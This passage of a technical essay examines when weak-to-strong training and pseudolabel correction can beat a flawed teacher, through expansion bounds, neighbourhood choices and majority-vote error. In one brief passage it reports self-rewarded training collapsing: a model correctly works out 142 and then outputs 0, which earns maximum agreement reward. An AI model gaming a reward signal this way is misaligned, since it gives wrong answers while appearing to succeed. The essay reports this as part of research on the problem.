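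A model trained this way can be more accurate than its pseudolabels, as in weak-to-strong generalization, but only because the pseudolabels' errors are random once the true label is fixed and so average out over many prompts. A weak teacher's errors depend on the prompt, as those of the two-word rule do, so training on more prompts of the same kind repeats the mistake.

The estimate also needs several sources with independent errors, which sampling the same teacher three times does not provide. Suppose every sample is 10 too high, plus a small independent error with an average square of 1. The shared error of 10 cancels when we compare two samples, so the average squared difference for each pair is 2. The formula then gives an average squared error of 1 for each sample, when the true value is 101.

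It is also hard to find a suitable distance for free text. Embeddings can place different answers to the same question, such as "Paris" and "Madrid", close together. The theory also assumes one true label for each prompt. If three sources each gave a different correct proof, the proofs would be far apart, and the method would estimate that all three sources were inaccurate.

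## Choosing which prompts count as neighbours

The expansion argument needs neighbouring prompts. The theorems allow any symmetric choice of neighbours, but only some choices are useful. We can test a choice against two of the earlier requirements. Carry-over requires that right answers stay right under the carrying rule, and consistency requires that the student's own answers match once we apply the rule.

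We can run the carry-over test before training a student because it involves only the prompts and the rule, but we need a student to run the consistency test.

### Paraphrases

A paraphrase is the same question in other words, so the carrying rule leaves the answer unchanged. Lang and colleagues used paraphrases as neighbours for their film reviews. Each prompt has few close paraphrases compared with all the prompts people might write, so these neighbourhoods are small.

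A correct answer to a prompt is also correct for a reworded version if the rewording is faithful, but it is not always easy to tell whether it is. For example, a problem about dividing 10 litres of water among 4 tanks could be reworded as one about dividing 10 passengers among 4 taxis. The arithmetic is the same, but the correct answer for the tanks, 2.5, is impossible for the taxis.

Consistency depends on how far the rewording goes. *Robust Reasoning Benchmark* (2026) applied 13 transformations to AIME problems. All the models handled semantic substitutions fairly well. Open-weight models lost much of their accuracy when the syntax was distorted or the text was visually encoded, and some scored zero. Frontier models were far more resilient. Milder changes also affected older models. Reordering independent premises cut their accuracy on deductive reasoning by over 30% in earlier work cited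 by *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (2026).

### Training on the answer to a reworded question

Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Co-rewarding*, used paraphrases to train models without reference answers. In the first version of their method, the model Qwen3-32B rewrites each mathematics question with new wording and a new real-world setting, and is instructed to keep the answer the same. The model being trained then writes eight responses to each version. The most frequent final answer to the reworded question becomes the pseudolabel for the original, and vice versa. Reinforcement learning rewards responses whose final answer matches the pseudolabel.

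The table shows the results of training on 7,500 questions from the MATH dataset. GSM8K contains school problems, which are easier than those in MATH-500.

| Training signal | Qwen3-8B-Base, MATH-500 | Qwen3-8B-Base, GSM8K | Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, MATH-500 | Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 72.4% | 27.8% | 39.2% | 65.7% |
| Majority answer to the same question, original questions only | 79.8% | 89.8% | 46.8% | 78.8% |
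| Majority answer to the same question, original and reworded questions | 80.2% | 93.5% | 48.0% | 80.5% |
| Majority answer to the other wording | 81.2% | 93.7% | 50.2% | 79.5% |
| True answers | 82.6% | 87.3% | 47.0% | 77.9% |

The third and fourth rows use the same questions, so the difference between them is the effect of exchanging pseudolabels between wordings. Exchanging them changed scores by 1.0 and 2.2 points on MATH-500, and by 0.2 and −1.1 points on GSM8K. These effects are small, since one point on MATH-500 is five of its 500 problems.

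The stronger claim for the method is that it prevents collapse. A model rewarded for agreeing with its own majority answer can get the maximum reward by always giving the same wrong answer. In one example, a model trained this way correctly worked out that the answer was 142 and then put 0 in the answer box. Rewording the questions does not rule this out, because a model that answers 0 to everything is consistent across paraphrases. Training with the method stayed stable on MATH but collapsed on DAPO-14k, another set of about 14,000 mathematics questions. Zhang and colleagues suggest this is because the rewriting changed the MATH questions more. It raised sentence complexity, as scored by a language model, by 9.05% for MATH and 4.19% for DAPO-14k. Their explanation is plausible, but two datasets are too few to establish it.

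In weak-to-strong training, a student that answered 0 to everything would disagree with a fixed teacher on most prompts, so the bound on its error would be high. In the first version of Co-rewarding, the pseudolabels come from the model being trained, so they can become wrong as the model does. A second version takes them from a slowly updated copy of the model, and it was stable on both datasets.

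We also don't know how often the rewritten questions kept their answers. Zhang and colleagues report that Qwen3-32B successfully rewrote 99.97% of the MATH questions, compared with 27.47% for a 1.7-billion-parameter model, but they do not explain how they judged success.

### Paraphrases that repeat the same mistake

A model that gets a question wrong because of a false belief will probably get a paraphrase of the question wrong too. Yang, Bian and colleagues (2026) raise this in *Co-RL* as a general problem with supervision from similar views. They therefore trained two separate models side by side, using each model's majority answer as the pseudolabel for the other, and measured how often the two majority answers agreed at the end of training.

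| Source of the pseudolabel | Average agreement |
|---|---|
| The model itself | 100% (by construction) |
| A separate model from the same family | 79.8% |
| A model from a different family | 68.4% |
| A model from a different family, with one of the two trained on reworded questions | 60.4% |

Average accuracy on seven benchmarks rose from 47.9% in the first row to 49.8% in the last. Across twelve training runs, lower agreement correlated with larger gains over self-supervision (0.88). Each row also changes which models or questions are used in training, so lower agreement may not be the cause of the gains.

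Yang and colleagues also analyse a simplified case in which all wrong answers to a prompt count as one answer. A model that learns from its own majority answer ends up right only if its starting probability of being right is above 1/2. Two models that learn from each other both end up right if their starting probabilities add up to more than 1. For example, a model that starts at 0.2 would fail alone but succeeds when paired with one that starts at 0.9, while two models that both start at 0.4 fail even together.

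The theorem concerns separately trained models, but it shows why close paraphrases may add little. If a model has nearly the same probability of being right on both wordings, the sum of the two exceeds 1 only when that probability is above 1/2, in which case the second wording is unnecessary.

In weak-to-strong generalization, paraphrases are most useful as neighbours when the teacher is more sensitive to wording than the student. The student should answer paraphrases alike, but the teacher's answers should vary. If the teacher is wrong on a prompt and on every paraphrase of it, the prompt has no correctly answered neighbour from which the right answer could spread.

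Yang and colleagues also tried supervision in one direction only, using a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model to pseudolabel data for a 7-billion-parameter one. The smaller model averaged 42.1% before training. The larger model's average rose from 50.4% to 55.8%, compared with 57.4% when the two models supervised each other. Because the larger model started ahead of its teacher, we can't tell from these averages how many of the teacher's mistakes it corrected.

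### Embedding balls

We can also define neighbours by their distance in an embedding. The cosine similarity of two embedded prompts is 1 when their lists of numbers point in the same direction. If E(x) is the embedding of prompt x, the distance between two prompts is

distance(x, y) = 1 − cosine similarity of E(x) and E(y).

The neighbourhood of x is the ball of all prompts within a chosen radius. Nobody has to write paraphrases, and the ball can include questions that people really ask. But the distance between two prompts doesn't show how their answers should differ, so the obvious carrying rule again leaves the answer unchanged.

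Semantic caches rely on this rule. They store a language model's answers and reuse one when a new prompt is similar enough to an old one. In *Efficient Prompt Caching via Embedding Similarity* (2024), GPT-4 judges whether the stored answer is a good response to the new prompt. This is the carry-over test if the stored answer was right. *MVR-cache* (2026) records whether the model's own answer to the new prompt matches the stored one, which is the consistency test.

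With a small radius, many prompts have no neighbours. *InstCache* (2024) tested an embedding cache on WildChat, a collection of real conversations with a chatbot. The cache found a match for 22.00% of prompts at a similarity threshold of 0.9 (a radius of 0.1) and for 17.68% at 0.95. In *SemanticALLI* (2026), 61.3% of 500 prompts had no match at a threshold of 0.90. These figures exaggerate the shortage, because a cache can only match a prompt to those it has already received, while the theorems concern all possible prompts.

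Even these small balls contained prompts with different requests. *InstCache* used another language model to check the matched pairs and concluded that a match does not reliably mean that two prompts are equivalent. The right radius also depends on the dataset. *KGCache* (2026), which reuses retrieved facts instead of answers, compared the facts stored for one question with those retrieved for a similar one. On one set of questions, the facts always overlapped completely at thresholds above 0.90, while on another the overlap was incomplete at every threshold tried.

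### Negation, swapped roles and numbers

Sometimes no radius works, because a prompt with a different answer is closer than a paraphrase. *Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (2026) gives the example of a long sentence saying that funding "may be available". Inserting "very well" after "may" produces a sentence with a similarity of 0.96 to the original. Negating one of the two sentences raises their similarity to 0.98. A ball with a radius of 0.04, wide enough to include the harmless edit, also includes the negation.

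Li, Michail and colleagues (2025), in *Sentence Smith*, measured how common this is. They started from pairs of paraphrases and made a third sentence by changing one element of meaning. A parser turned one of the paraphrases into a graph of who does what to whom, a rule altered the graph, and a generator turned it back into text. An entailment classifier then kept only the clearest contradictions. Two annotators each checked 100 pairs from each of two datasets and found that the meaning had changed in 98% to 100% of them.

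The table shows how often the altered sentence was at least as close to the original as the true paraphrase was, across 29 embedding models.

| Change | Example | Altered sentence at least as close |
|---|---|---|
| Opposite word | "big" becomes "small" | 30.96% |
| Negation | "need" becomes "don't need" | 29.17% |
| Swapped roles | The snake bites the tiger, or the tiger bites the snake | 20.84% |
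| Removed detail | The sentence no longer names who was bitten | 10.33% |
| More general word | "snake" becomes "animal" | 8.69% |

In each of these cases, any ball around the original that includes the paraphrase also includes the altered sentence. The rates vary a lot between models, and the best model, sentence-t5-large, did well on every kind of change. A good embedding model therefore reduces the problem. But Li and colleagues kept only clear contradictions, so their test does not cover subtler changes that can also alter an answer.

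Changes to numbers cause similar problems. *Generative Caching for Structurally Similar Prompts and Responses* (2025) tested shopping requests that differed only in details such as the item and its price. Every match by an embedding cache returned a wrong answer. *MATH-Perturb* (Huang, Guo and colleagues, 2025) made small edits to 279 competition problems, mostly to the numbers, so that every answer changed. It then used the embedding of each edited problem to search for its original among all 279. The mean reciprocal rank, which is 1 if the original always comes first, was 0.995.

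A ball that joins prompts with different answers also makes the consistency test less informative. Embedding balls can do this, so a student can fail the test on them because it is right as well as because it is unreliable. Suppose 10% of links join such prompts, and the carrying rule leaves answers unchanged. A perfect student then fails the test on those links, because it has to change its answer to stay right. With a tolerance of 20%, Markov's inequality allows up to half of all prompts to count as non-robust.

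### Templates with a rule for the new answer

Template neighbours are copies of one problem with different details filled in. Their answers differ, so the carrying rule has to change the answer too. For example, the answer to "Pens cost £3 each. Maya buys 4 pens and a £5 notebook. How much does she pay?" is £17. In a neighbouring problem, she buys 7 pens. The rule adds £3 for each of the 3 extra pens, which gives £26.

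We can apply the rule without knowing the correct answer to either prompt. It also maps wrong answers to wrong answers, as the argument for uncovered prompts requires, because adding £9 to a wrong total for one prompt never gives the right total for the other.

Whether a student is consistent now depends on the kind of mistake it makes:

| Student's method | Answer for 4 pens | Answer predicted by the rule for 7 pens | Student's answer for 7 pens | Consistent? |
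|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | £17 | £26 | £26 | Yes |
| Forgets the notebook | £12 | £21 | £21 | Yes |
| Buys a notebook with every pen | £32 | £41 | £56 | No |

The last student fails the consistency test even though it uses the same faulty method both times. This matters little for the bound on covered prompts. But the bound on uncovered prompts also requires enough consistency on wrong answers, and a student can pass the test on its right answers without meeting that requirement.

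A program could instead ignore the student's first answer and solve the neighbouring problem itself. This program would pass the carry-over test, but it would turn wrong answers into right ones. The consistency test would then only check whether the student got the neighbouring problem right.

Someone has to write the rule for each template, although a program can sometimes learn it. In the study of shopping requests, a language model wrote a program for each group of similar requests, and the program filled in each new request's details. These programs handled over 97% of requests, and about 2% of their answers were wrong. GPT-4.1 judged the answers, and people checked 5% of them. The same approach may not work as well for mathematics, because solving a new problem is much harder than filling in an item and a price.

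### How consistent models are across templates

In *On Memorization of Large Language Models in Logical Reasoning*, Xie, Huang and colleagues (2024) measured consistency on "Knights and Knaves" puzzles. Knights always tell the truth, knaves always lie, and the solver must work out who is who from their statements. A program generates each puzzle, replaces one statement or part of one, and computes the new solution.

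Their consistency ratio is the share of solved puzzles that a model still solves after the change. They combine it with accuracy into a memorization score:

score = accuracy × (1 − consistency ratio).

The score is the share of puzzles that a model solves at first but gets wrong after a small change. A model that solves 90% of puzzles and still solves 60% of those after a change would score 0.36. After fine-tuning, models scored around 0.5 on the eight-person puzzles they had trained on. The models were more consistent when only the names or the order of the statements changed than when the logic did.

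In one change, Xie and colleagues redefined knights as liars and knaves as truth-tellers, so the carrying rule was just to swap the two words in the answer. Accuracy fell almost to zero. They suggest that the models relied on the usual meaning of "knight" and disregarded the new definition. Students can therefore fail the consistency test even when a simple rule passes the carry-over test perfectly.

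### Small edits that need a new method

A template rule works only while the problem keeps its structure. If the shop offers a discount on orders of more than 5 pens, the rule that adds £3 per pen gives the wrong total for 7 pens.

Huang and colleagues studied such cases by making a simple edit and a hard edit to each of their 279 problems. The original method still solves the problem after the simple edit but fails after the hard one. Both edits were as small as possible and changed the answer. Twelve doctoral students wrote the problems and double-checked their own work, and a second annotator independently checked each answer. The researchers also reviewed every problem on which OpenAI's o1-mini disagreed with the annotated answer.

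One original problem asks for all integers n for which ⌊n²/4⌋ − ⌊n/2⌋² = 2, where ⌊ ⌋ means rounding down. The only solution is 5. The hard version asks for the smallest integer n for which ⌊n²/9⌋ − ⌊n/3⌋² = 2, which is 10. A general rule about replacing 2 with 3 could not turn the first answer into the second.

All 18 models they tested did worse after hard edits. The table shows the accuracy of five of them.

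| Model | Original | Simple edit | Hard edit | Drop from original to hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | 94.3% | 95.0% | 78.5% | 15.8 points |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 92.5% | 91.0% | 78.1% | 14.3 points |
| GPT-4o | 67.0% | 62.0% | 39.4% | 27.6 points |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 64.5% | 58.4% | 38.7% | 25.8 points |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 36.6% | 31.5% | 10.0% | 26.5 points |

The results for simple edits limit how often a model can have been right on the original problem but wrong on the simple version. Since o1-mini was wrong on only 5.0% of the simple versions, at most 5.0% of problems can show this inconsistency. For GPT-4o the limit is 38.0%, which is too high to be very informative. Similar accuracy on two sets of prompts does not establish consistency unless both accuracies are high.

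The drop after hard edits could reflect memorization or the greater difficulty of the edited problems. To separate these causes, Huang and colleagues looked at hard versions that a model got wrong despite solving the original or the simple version. They inspected 20 errors and attributed 40% of o1-mini's and 25% of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's to memorization, such as applying the old method or assuming that the old conditions still held. Both shares are very uncertain because the samples are so small. The 25%, for example, could be anywhere from about 11% to 47%.

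They also showed models the original problem and its solution before asking the edited problem. This helped nearly all models when the edits were simple. When the edits were hard, it fixed some errors but caused others, and most models gained less than 5 points overall. An answer to a neighbouring prompt can therefore mislead a model when the same method doesn't work on the new prompt.

These models date from early 2025 or before, and current models are much stronger, so the size of the drop is out of date. The newer AIME results are encouraging for frontier models, but they come from distorted versions of problems rather than edits that require a new method.

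The embeddings barely separated the two kinds of edit, with a mean reciprocal rank of 0.986 for hard edits and 0.995 for simple ones. We cannot tell from distance alone whether a template rule still applies.

### Comparing and auditing neighbourhoods

| Neighbours | Does a right answer carry over? | Does the student answer neighbours alike? |
|---|---|---|
| Paraphrases | Yes, unchanged, if the rewording is faithful | Often for natural rewordings, less often for distorted text; a student that always gives the same answer also passes |
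| Embedding balls | Not reliably, since negations, swapped roles and new numbers stay close | A student that is right must fail wherever the answers differ |
| Templates | Yes, by a known rule, as long as the problem keeps its structure | Varies widely; fine-tuned models often failed when the logic of a puzzle changed |

Templates are the best choice for tasks with numerical answers if someone can write the rule. For most other text, paraphrases are safer than embedding balls. Embeddings can still help to find candidate neighbours if a separate check removes those with different answers.

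Whichever neighbourhood we choose, we can audit it by checking a sample of pairs by hand:

1. Write down the neighbourhood, the carrying rule and the sameness relation before looking at any student's answers.
2. Draw prompts at random, and for each one draw a random neighbour. Take a separate sample of pairs that join a good prompt to a bad one, because the correction argument uses those links.
3. Have two people independently work out the right answers to both prompts. Apply the carrying rule in each direction and check that the result is right. For uncovered prompts, also check that some typical wrong answers stay wrong.
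4. Calculate an upper limit on the share of faulty links. With no failures in 100 pairs, the limit is about 3%, as in Zhu and Kang's check of GPT-5. With 5 failures, it is about 10%.
5. Run the student on the same pairs and count how often it is inconsistent, separately for its right and wrong answers. Look for a single answer that it repeats across unrelated prompts.
6. If too many links fail, narrow the neighbourhood or correct the rule, and then draw a new sample. The old pairs no longer give a fair estimate, because they guided the change.

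## Choosing regions and calculating expansion

After choosing the neighbours, we divide the prompts into regions and find the expansion value c for each region. Dividing the same prompts differently can give very different values of c, even with the same teacher and student.

### Problems that share an answer

In the classifier theorems, each region has one true label. For questions with short answers, this definition would allow a region containing every problem whose answer is 42, but that region would be useless. "What is 6 × 7?" and "How many US gallons are in a barrel of oil?" are not linked because they are not paraphrases, so a right answer to one cannot spread to the other.

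We could instead treat all problems with the answer 42 as neighbours. Suppose there are 100 of them and the teacher is wrong on 16. Every good prompt is then a neighbour of every bad one, so c is just under 1. But if a student gets 90 right and 10 wrong, every prompt has a neighbour that the student answers differently. The student is then not strictly robust on any prompt, so the theorem does not apply.

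The average-case version allows some inconsistency. But with these neighbours, the consistency of a right answer is the student's accuracy on the rest of the region, so to check the condition we would have to measure the error that the theorem is supposed to bound.

A shared answer is also unnecessary, because the proof by Lang and colleagues uses it only to carry a right answer from one neighbour to another, and the carrying rule already does this.

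### One hundred prompts in 20 families

Suppose we write each of 20 questions in five ways, giving 20 families of five paraphrases. Each prompt's only neighbours are the other four in its family. The teacher's results are as follows.

| Number of families | Teacher is right on | Good prompts | Bad prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | All 5 paraphrases | 60 | 0 |
| 6 | 4 of 5 | 24 | 6 |
| 2 | None | 0 | 10 |

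The teacher's error rate α is 0.16. If all 100 prompts form one region, the 60 prompts in the fully right families make up 71% of the good prompts, but they have no bad neighbours. If the student class includes a student that is right and consistent on exactly these 60, c is 0 and the bound is no better than the trivial one.

Raising q to exempt this set does not help much. The simpler theorem for covered prompts requires q to be below 0.51 here, which is too low to exempt it. The tighter version allows a q of 0.72, but the next worst set adds the four good prompts of one mixed family. That set's neighbours include only 1 of the 16 bad prompts, which limits c to about 0.08. For a student that disagrees with the teacher on 6% of prompts, the bound is about 0.20, which is above the teacher's error.

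The result changes if each mixed family is its own region. Such a region has four good prompts and one bad one, so α is 0.2. Any set of good prompts has the bad prompt as a neighbour, so its neighbours include 100% of the region's bad prompts. The definition requires this percentage to be more than c times the percentage of the region's good prompts that are in the set. The latter is at most 100%, so c can take any value below 1.

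A consistent student that is right on all five paraphrases disagrees with the teacher on one of them, so d is 0.2. The simpler formula then gives a bound of about

0.2 + 0.2 × (1 − 3/2) = 0.1,

and the tighter one gives about 0. The student's true error is 0.

In the fully right families, a student that agrees with the teacher makes no mistakes. The theorems do not cover the two fully wrong families, where α is 1, so we must allow for ten errors there. Weighting the three kinds of family by size gives an overall bound of 0.13 with the simpler formula and 0.10 with the tighter one. The error can therefore fall from 0.16 to 0.10.

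We could also merge the six mixed families into one region without changing c, because they all have the same proportions of good and bad prompts. For example, a student that is right and consistent on three of the families is right on half of the good prompts, and half of the bad prompts are neighbours of these. Merging is useful in practice because five paraphrases are too few to estimate the teacher's accuracy on one family precisely. If the teacher is right on four of five sampled paraphrases, the 95% interval for its accuracy on all paraphrases of that question is 28% to over 99%.

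A consistent student gives one answer to all five paraphrases in a family. If it disagrees with the teacher as little as possible, that answer is the one the teacher gives most often, as in a majority vote. The student therefore corrects the teacher's errors when the teacher is right on three or four of the five, but gets all five wrong when the teacher is right on only two and repeats one wrong answer on the other three.

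### Mistakes that every paraphrase repeats

The ten remaining errors are systematic, meaning that the teacher makes them on a prompt and all its neighbours. Even if a student's earlier training enabled it to produce the right answers, it would have to contradict every pseudolabel in the family to do so. With paraphrases as neighbours, expansion can therefore explain only the correction of inconsistent mistakes.

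Grouping problems by the method that solves them can sometimes link problems that other groupings would separate. *VAR-MATH* (2025) builds such groups by writing a problem with symbols and substituting up to five sets of numbers. Its strict score counts a problem as solved only if a model solves every version. Choosing regions requires more detail, because the strict score treats a group with one mistake the same as a group with five.

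Suppose each fully wrong family in the example uses the same method as two of the fully right ones, and a template rule links all 15 prompts. The region then has ten good prompts and five bad ones, so α is 1/3, and c is again just under 1. A student that answers all 15 correctly disagrees with the teacher on a third of them. The tighter bound is about 0, so both systematic errors are now correctable. This might happen if the teacher knows the method but makes arithmetic mistakes with large numbers.

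If the teacher's method is wrong, it will fail on all three families, and grouping them will not help. The larger region also requires the student to answer consistently across more prompts. One inconsistent answer makes all 15 prompts non-robust, compared with five in a paraphrase family. The multiplier on non-robust prompts in the simpler bound also rises from 0.67 to 2 because α is higher.

### How many mistakes are inconsistent

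*Same Question, Different Answers* (Faghih, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models on sets of paraphrases. GPT-4.1-mini wrote the paraphrases, and a language-model judge and a two-way entailment check removed those that seemed to change the question. The models answered without random sampling, so any variation came from the wording. The table gives six of the results, comparing a model's average error across the wordings with the error of a majority vote over them. SimpleQA contains factual questions.

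| Model and dataset | Average error | Error of the majority vote |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, GSM8K | 10.3% | 6.4% |
| Qwen-3 4B, GSM8K | 14.4% | 9.3% |
| Qwen-3 0.6B, GSM8K | 41.7% | 39.7% |
| GPT-4.1, MATH-500 | 9.5% | 9.1% |
| Llama-3 8B, MATH-500 | 73.4% | 73.6% |
| GPT-4o, SimpleQA | 82.6% | 83.7% |

In the first row, voting removes 38% of the errors, which happens to be almost the same as the 6 in 16 of the invented example. It removes far fewer in the third and fourth rows, and in the last two it adds errors, because those models are wrong on most questions. (On SimpleQA, the error includes questions the model declined to answer.)

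Some of the inconsistency on GSM8K may come from faulty paraphrases. All 13 models did worse on the paraphrases than on the original wording, by 3.3 to 6.4 points, and the strongest models lost about as much as the weakest. We would expect this if a few percent of the paraphrases had changed the question. People who checked about 1,250 pairs agreed that both versions were the same question 92% to 98% of the time, depending on the dataset. Faghih and colleagues report that a stricter check did not change their conclusions.

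*Beyond Compression* (2026) used three paraphrases of each mathematics problem and 16 attempts at each paraphrase, and counted a paraphrase as solved if any attempt was right. The base version of Qwen3-4B solved all three paraphrases for 26% of problems, one or two for 27%, and none for 47%. For the fully trained version, the figures were 84%, 5% and 11%. The trained version was much more consistent, but when either version missed at least one paraphrase of a problem, it missed all three about two thirds of the time.

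### Two sources of error in a majority vote

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, separate the same two kinds of mistake mathematically. They study models that train on their own majority answers, but the calculation applies to any source of pseudolabels. Suppose a question has two possible answers and a model gives the right one with probability ρ. We draw an odd number m of independent answers and take the majority. The probability that the majority is wrong is

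error = B + (1 − 2B) × V.

Here B is 1 if the model's most common answer is wrong and 0 if it is right. V is the probability that the sampled majority differs from the most common answer, and it shrinks exponentially as m grows:

V ≤ exp(−2m(ρ − ½)²).

If B is 0, the error is V, so more samples reduce it. If B is 1, the error is 1 − V, so more samples increase it.

For example, suppose ρ is 0.7 for 90% of questions and 0.3 for the other 10%. The exact errors are:

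| Samples per question | Error where ρ = 0.7 | Error where ρ = 0.3 | Overall error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.70 | 0.34 |
| 5 | 0.16 | 0.84 | 0.23 |
| 25 | 0.02 | 0.98 | 0.11 |
| 101 | Below 0.001 | Above 0.999 | 0.10 |

As the number of samples grows, the overall error approaches but never goes below 0.10, the share of questions whose most common answer is wrong. The formula also applies to paraphrase families if each sample is the teacher's answer to a randomly chosen paraphrase. In the 100-prompt example, one random paraphrase per family gives an expected error of 0.16. With many paraphrases, the error approaches 0.10, which comes from the two fully wrong families.

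*Two Calls, Two Moments, and the Vote-Accuracy Curve of Repeated LLM Inference* (2026) points out that, with enough votes, a question that a model gets right 51% of the time almost always ends up right, while one it gets right 49% of the time almost always ends up wrong.

With more than two possible answers, the right one can win with less than half of the votes. *Rethinking Neural Thickets Without Weight Perturbations* (2026) proves that a vote over m samples fails to pick the most common answer with probability at most (k − 1) × exp(−mγ²/2), where k is the number of possible answers and γ is the most common answer's lead in probability over the next one. If there are ten possible answers, the right one has probability 0.40 and the runner-up has 0.25, a vote over 500 samples is wrong at most about 3% of the time. The expansion theorems do not apply to such a family because α is 0.60, so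 they do not cover some mistakes that a vote can correct.

In *When Does Overriding the Majority Vote Help?* (2026), three models each answered 150 questions 16 times, and the majority answer was right in 78.4% of cases. When it was wrong, the right answer appeared among the 16 responses only 43% of the time, so no method of choosing among the responses could have found it in the other 57%.

More votes can also make a model's judgement worse. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) looked at the 19.8% of grading decisions on which a model was usually wrong. A single vote was right 10.5% of the time, and a majority of five 4.4%. A majority of nine was necessarily never right, because the paper used those same nine votes to select the decisions.

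We can't tell from agreement among a model's answers which kind of mistake it is making. Wang and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on its own majority answers to 30 difficult competition problems. Almost all of these pseudolabels were wrong. During training, the model's answers to each problem became nearly unanimous, while its accuracy fell to zero. Wang and colleagues conclude that detecting a wrong majority generally requires outside information. Their training method tries to reduce only the effects of sampling error.

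### Estimating c from a sample

In the invented example we could count every prompt. For real prompts, the definition of c involves everything people might write, so we have to estimate it. For pseudolabel correction, Lang and colleagues' procedure works as follows:

1. Draw a sample of good prompts and a sample of bad prompts.
2. For each bad prompt, generate a neighbour that is a good prompt. Lang and colleagues call the program that does this a neighbourhood oracle. We need it because prompts in an ordinary sample are rarely neighbours.
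3. Train a student and find the set U of good prompts on which it is right and robust.
4. Divide the share of bad prompts whose generated neighbour is in U by the share of good prompts in U.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 with other students and take the smallest ratio.

For example, if 80 of 100 bad prompts have their generated neighbour in U, and U contains 90% of the good prompts, the ratio is 0.80/0.90, or about 0.89.

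Apart from sampling error, the generator can only make this ratio too low. If the generated neighbour is in U, the bad prompt has a neighbour in U, but if the generated neighbour is outside U, another paraphrase might still be inside.

Step 5 is the hard part because the theorem needs the worst set that any student in the class can produce, and Lang and colleagues know of no efficient way to find it. If every subset of the prompts had to expand, checking the condition exactly would be coNP-complete, so there is probably no fast method. They therefore retrained the student on random subsets in the film-review test, using 80% of the covered training reviews in each of the five runs. They used the other 20%, with the teacher's labels rather than the true ones, to decide when to stop training.

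Bounding one student's error doesn't require the search, because the proof uses only that student's set U. Suppose the 100 prompts again form one region, and a student is right on every family except the two fully wrong ones. Its U contains all 84 good prompts, which have 6 of the 16 bad prompts as neighbours, so its ratio is 6/16 = 0.375. The student disagrees with the teacher on 6% of prompts, and the tighter formula gives exactly its true error, 0.10.

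But to find U, we had to check the student's answers, so we could have counted its mistakes directly. The worst case over the whole class is more useful because it also covers students we have not tested. Lang and colleagues present their estimate as a way to test whether the assumptions hold in practice and do not use it in training.

### How large the sample must be

Theorem 5.1 in Lang and colleagues' paper limits, for all sets at once, how far the measured ratio can exceed the true one. The limit depends on how flexible the collection of sets is, as measured by its VC dimension. This is the largest number of prompts that the sets can divide in every possible way. To divide three prompts in every way, the collection needs a set containing none of them, a set containing only the first, and so on for all eight combinations.

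Write V for the VC dimension and q for the smallest share of good prompts that any of the sets contains. If we sample n bad prompts and n/q good ones, N in total, then with probability at least 1 − δ every set satisfies

measured ratio − true ratio ≤ 20 × √[(V ln(2eN/V) + ln(8/δ))/(nq²)].

The guarantee requires very large samples. SentenceBERT represents each review with 768 numbers, so V is at most 769 for linear classifiers if we ignore the robustness requirement. With q = 0.5 and 95% confidence, a margin of 0.1 requires over 2 billion bad prompts and twice as many good ones. A simpler result from the same proof requires about 26,500 bad prompts and 53,000 good ones, but it only ensures accurate ratios for five students trained on separate data. The film-review test had only 100 to 165 bad prompts per label.

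These are worst-case guarantees, and ordinary sampling error is much smaller. If 80 of 100 generated neighbours fall in U, the 95% interval for the true share runs from about 71% to 87%. But that interval applies to a single set chosen in advance and doesn't account for searching over sets to find the worst one.

### The same bound for texts

The theorem carries over to students that write text. Once we fix the checker, every student has a set of prompts on which its text is correct and a set on which it is wrong. The proof uses nothing else about the outputs, so it holds however long or varied the texts are. The sets in the expansion condition contain only robust prompts, so we must also fix the sameness relation and the carrying rule. The generator must not depend on the sample.

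Bai and colleagues did something similar with outlines of cell nuclei, which are also complex outputs. They counted an outline of a separate nucleus as correct if the area it shared with the true outline was more than 70% of the two outlines' combined area. For overlapping nuclei, the threshold was 50%, and the outline also had to cover at least 10 pixels of the overlap. These rules let them calculate c as an ordinary ratio. Different thresholds would have changed which prompts counted as good, and so could have changed both α and c.

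The limit on V does not extend to sequences as easily. Lang and colleagues prove that the mistake sets have a VC dimension no higher than that of the classifiers, but only for two labels. With two labels, a student that is wrong must have given the other label, so its mistakes determine all its answers. This no longer holds when the outputs are text, because almost any text could be a wrong answer.

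We can still get a crude limit by counting, because a collection of K sets has a VC dimension of at most log₂ K. A model with 7 billion 16-bit parameters has 2 to the power of 112 billion possible settings, so V is at most 112 billion, which is far too high to be useful. For 20 particular students, V is at most 4.

### What can make the estimate wrong

A checker's mistakes can look like expansion. Suppose the teacher answers every prompt in three families correctly, but the checker doesn't recognize an unusual answer format and rejects one answer in each family. Each family then appears to have four good prompts and one bad one, which is the pattern that gave a c of almost 1. We should therefore re-check bad prompts whose neighbours are all good, especially if the teacher's answers differ only in format.

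The generated neighbours also have to be good prompts, which is harder to ensure for text. For the two-word rule, inserting the right trigger word was enough. With a language model as the teacher, we have to write paraphrases and check the teacher's answer to each one until we find a correct answer, which never happens if the error is systematic.

Prompts with no good neighbour must stay in the sample and count as misses, because dropping them inflates c. With all 100 prompts in one region, the student that is right on 18 families has a ratio of 6/16. If we drop the ten bad prompts without good neighbours, the ratio becomes 6/6. The simpler formula then gives a bound of 0.06 + 0.16 × (1 − 3/2) = −0.02, which is impossible for an error rate. If we stop looking for a good neighbour after a fixed number of attempts, we should also count the prompt as a miss, which can only lower the estimate.

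The paraphrase may also have changed the question. If we can't tell whether it did, we can calculate c twice, once counting all the doubtful links and once counting none, and use the lower value.

The search for the worst set can fail even if every verdict is right. Two random subsets that each contain 80% of the data share, on average, 80% of their prompts, so the students trained on them are likely to be similar. In the 100-prompt example, suppose each training run uses one random prompt from every family, and the student gives the teacher's answer to that prompt throughout the family. A run produces the worst set only if it draws the bad prompt in all six mixed families, which has a probability of (1/5)⁶, or 1 in 15,625.

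In five runs, the most likely outcome is that the worst student has learned the wrong answer in two of the mixed families. With one region, its ratio is 0.28, so we would report a c of 0.28 when the true value is 0. More runs would reduce this error only slowly. A better search would look for training samples that produce students with low ratios, for example by choosing the bad prompt from as many mixed families as possible.

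## Stating coverage for prompts and for outputs

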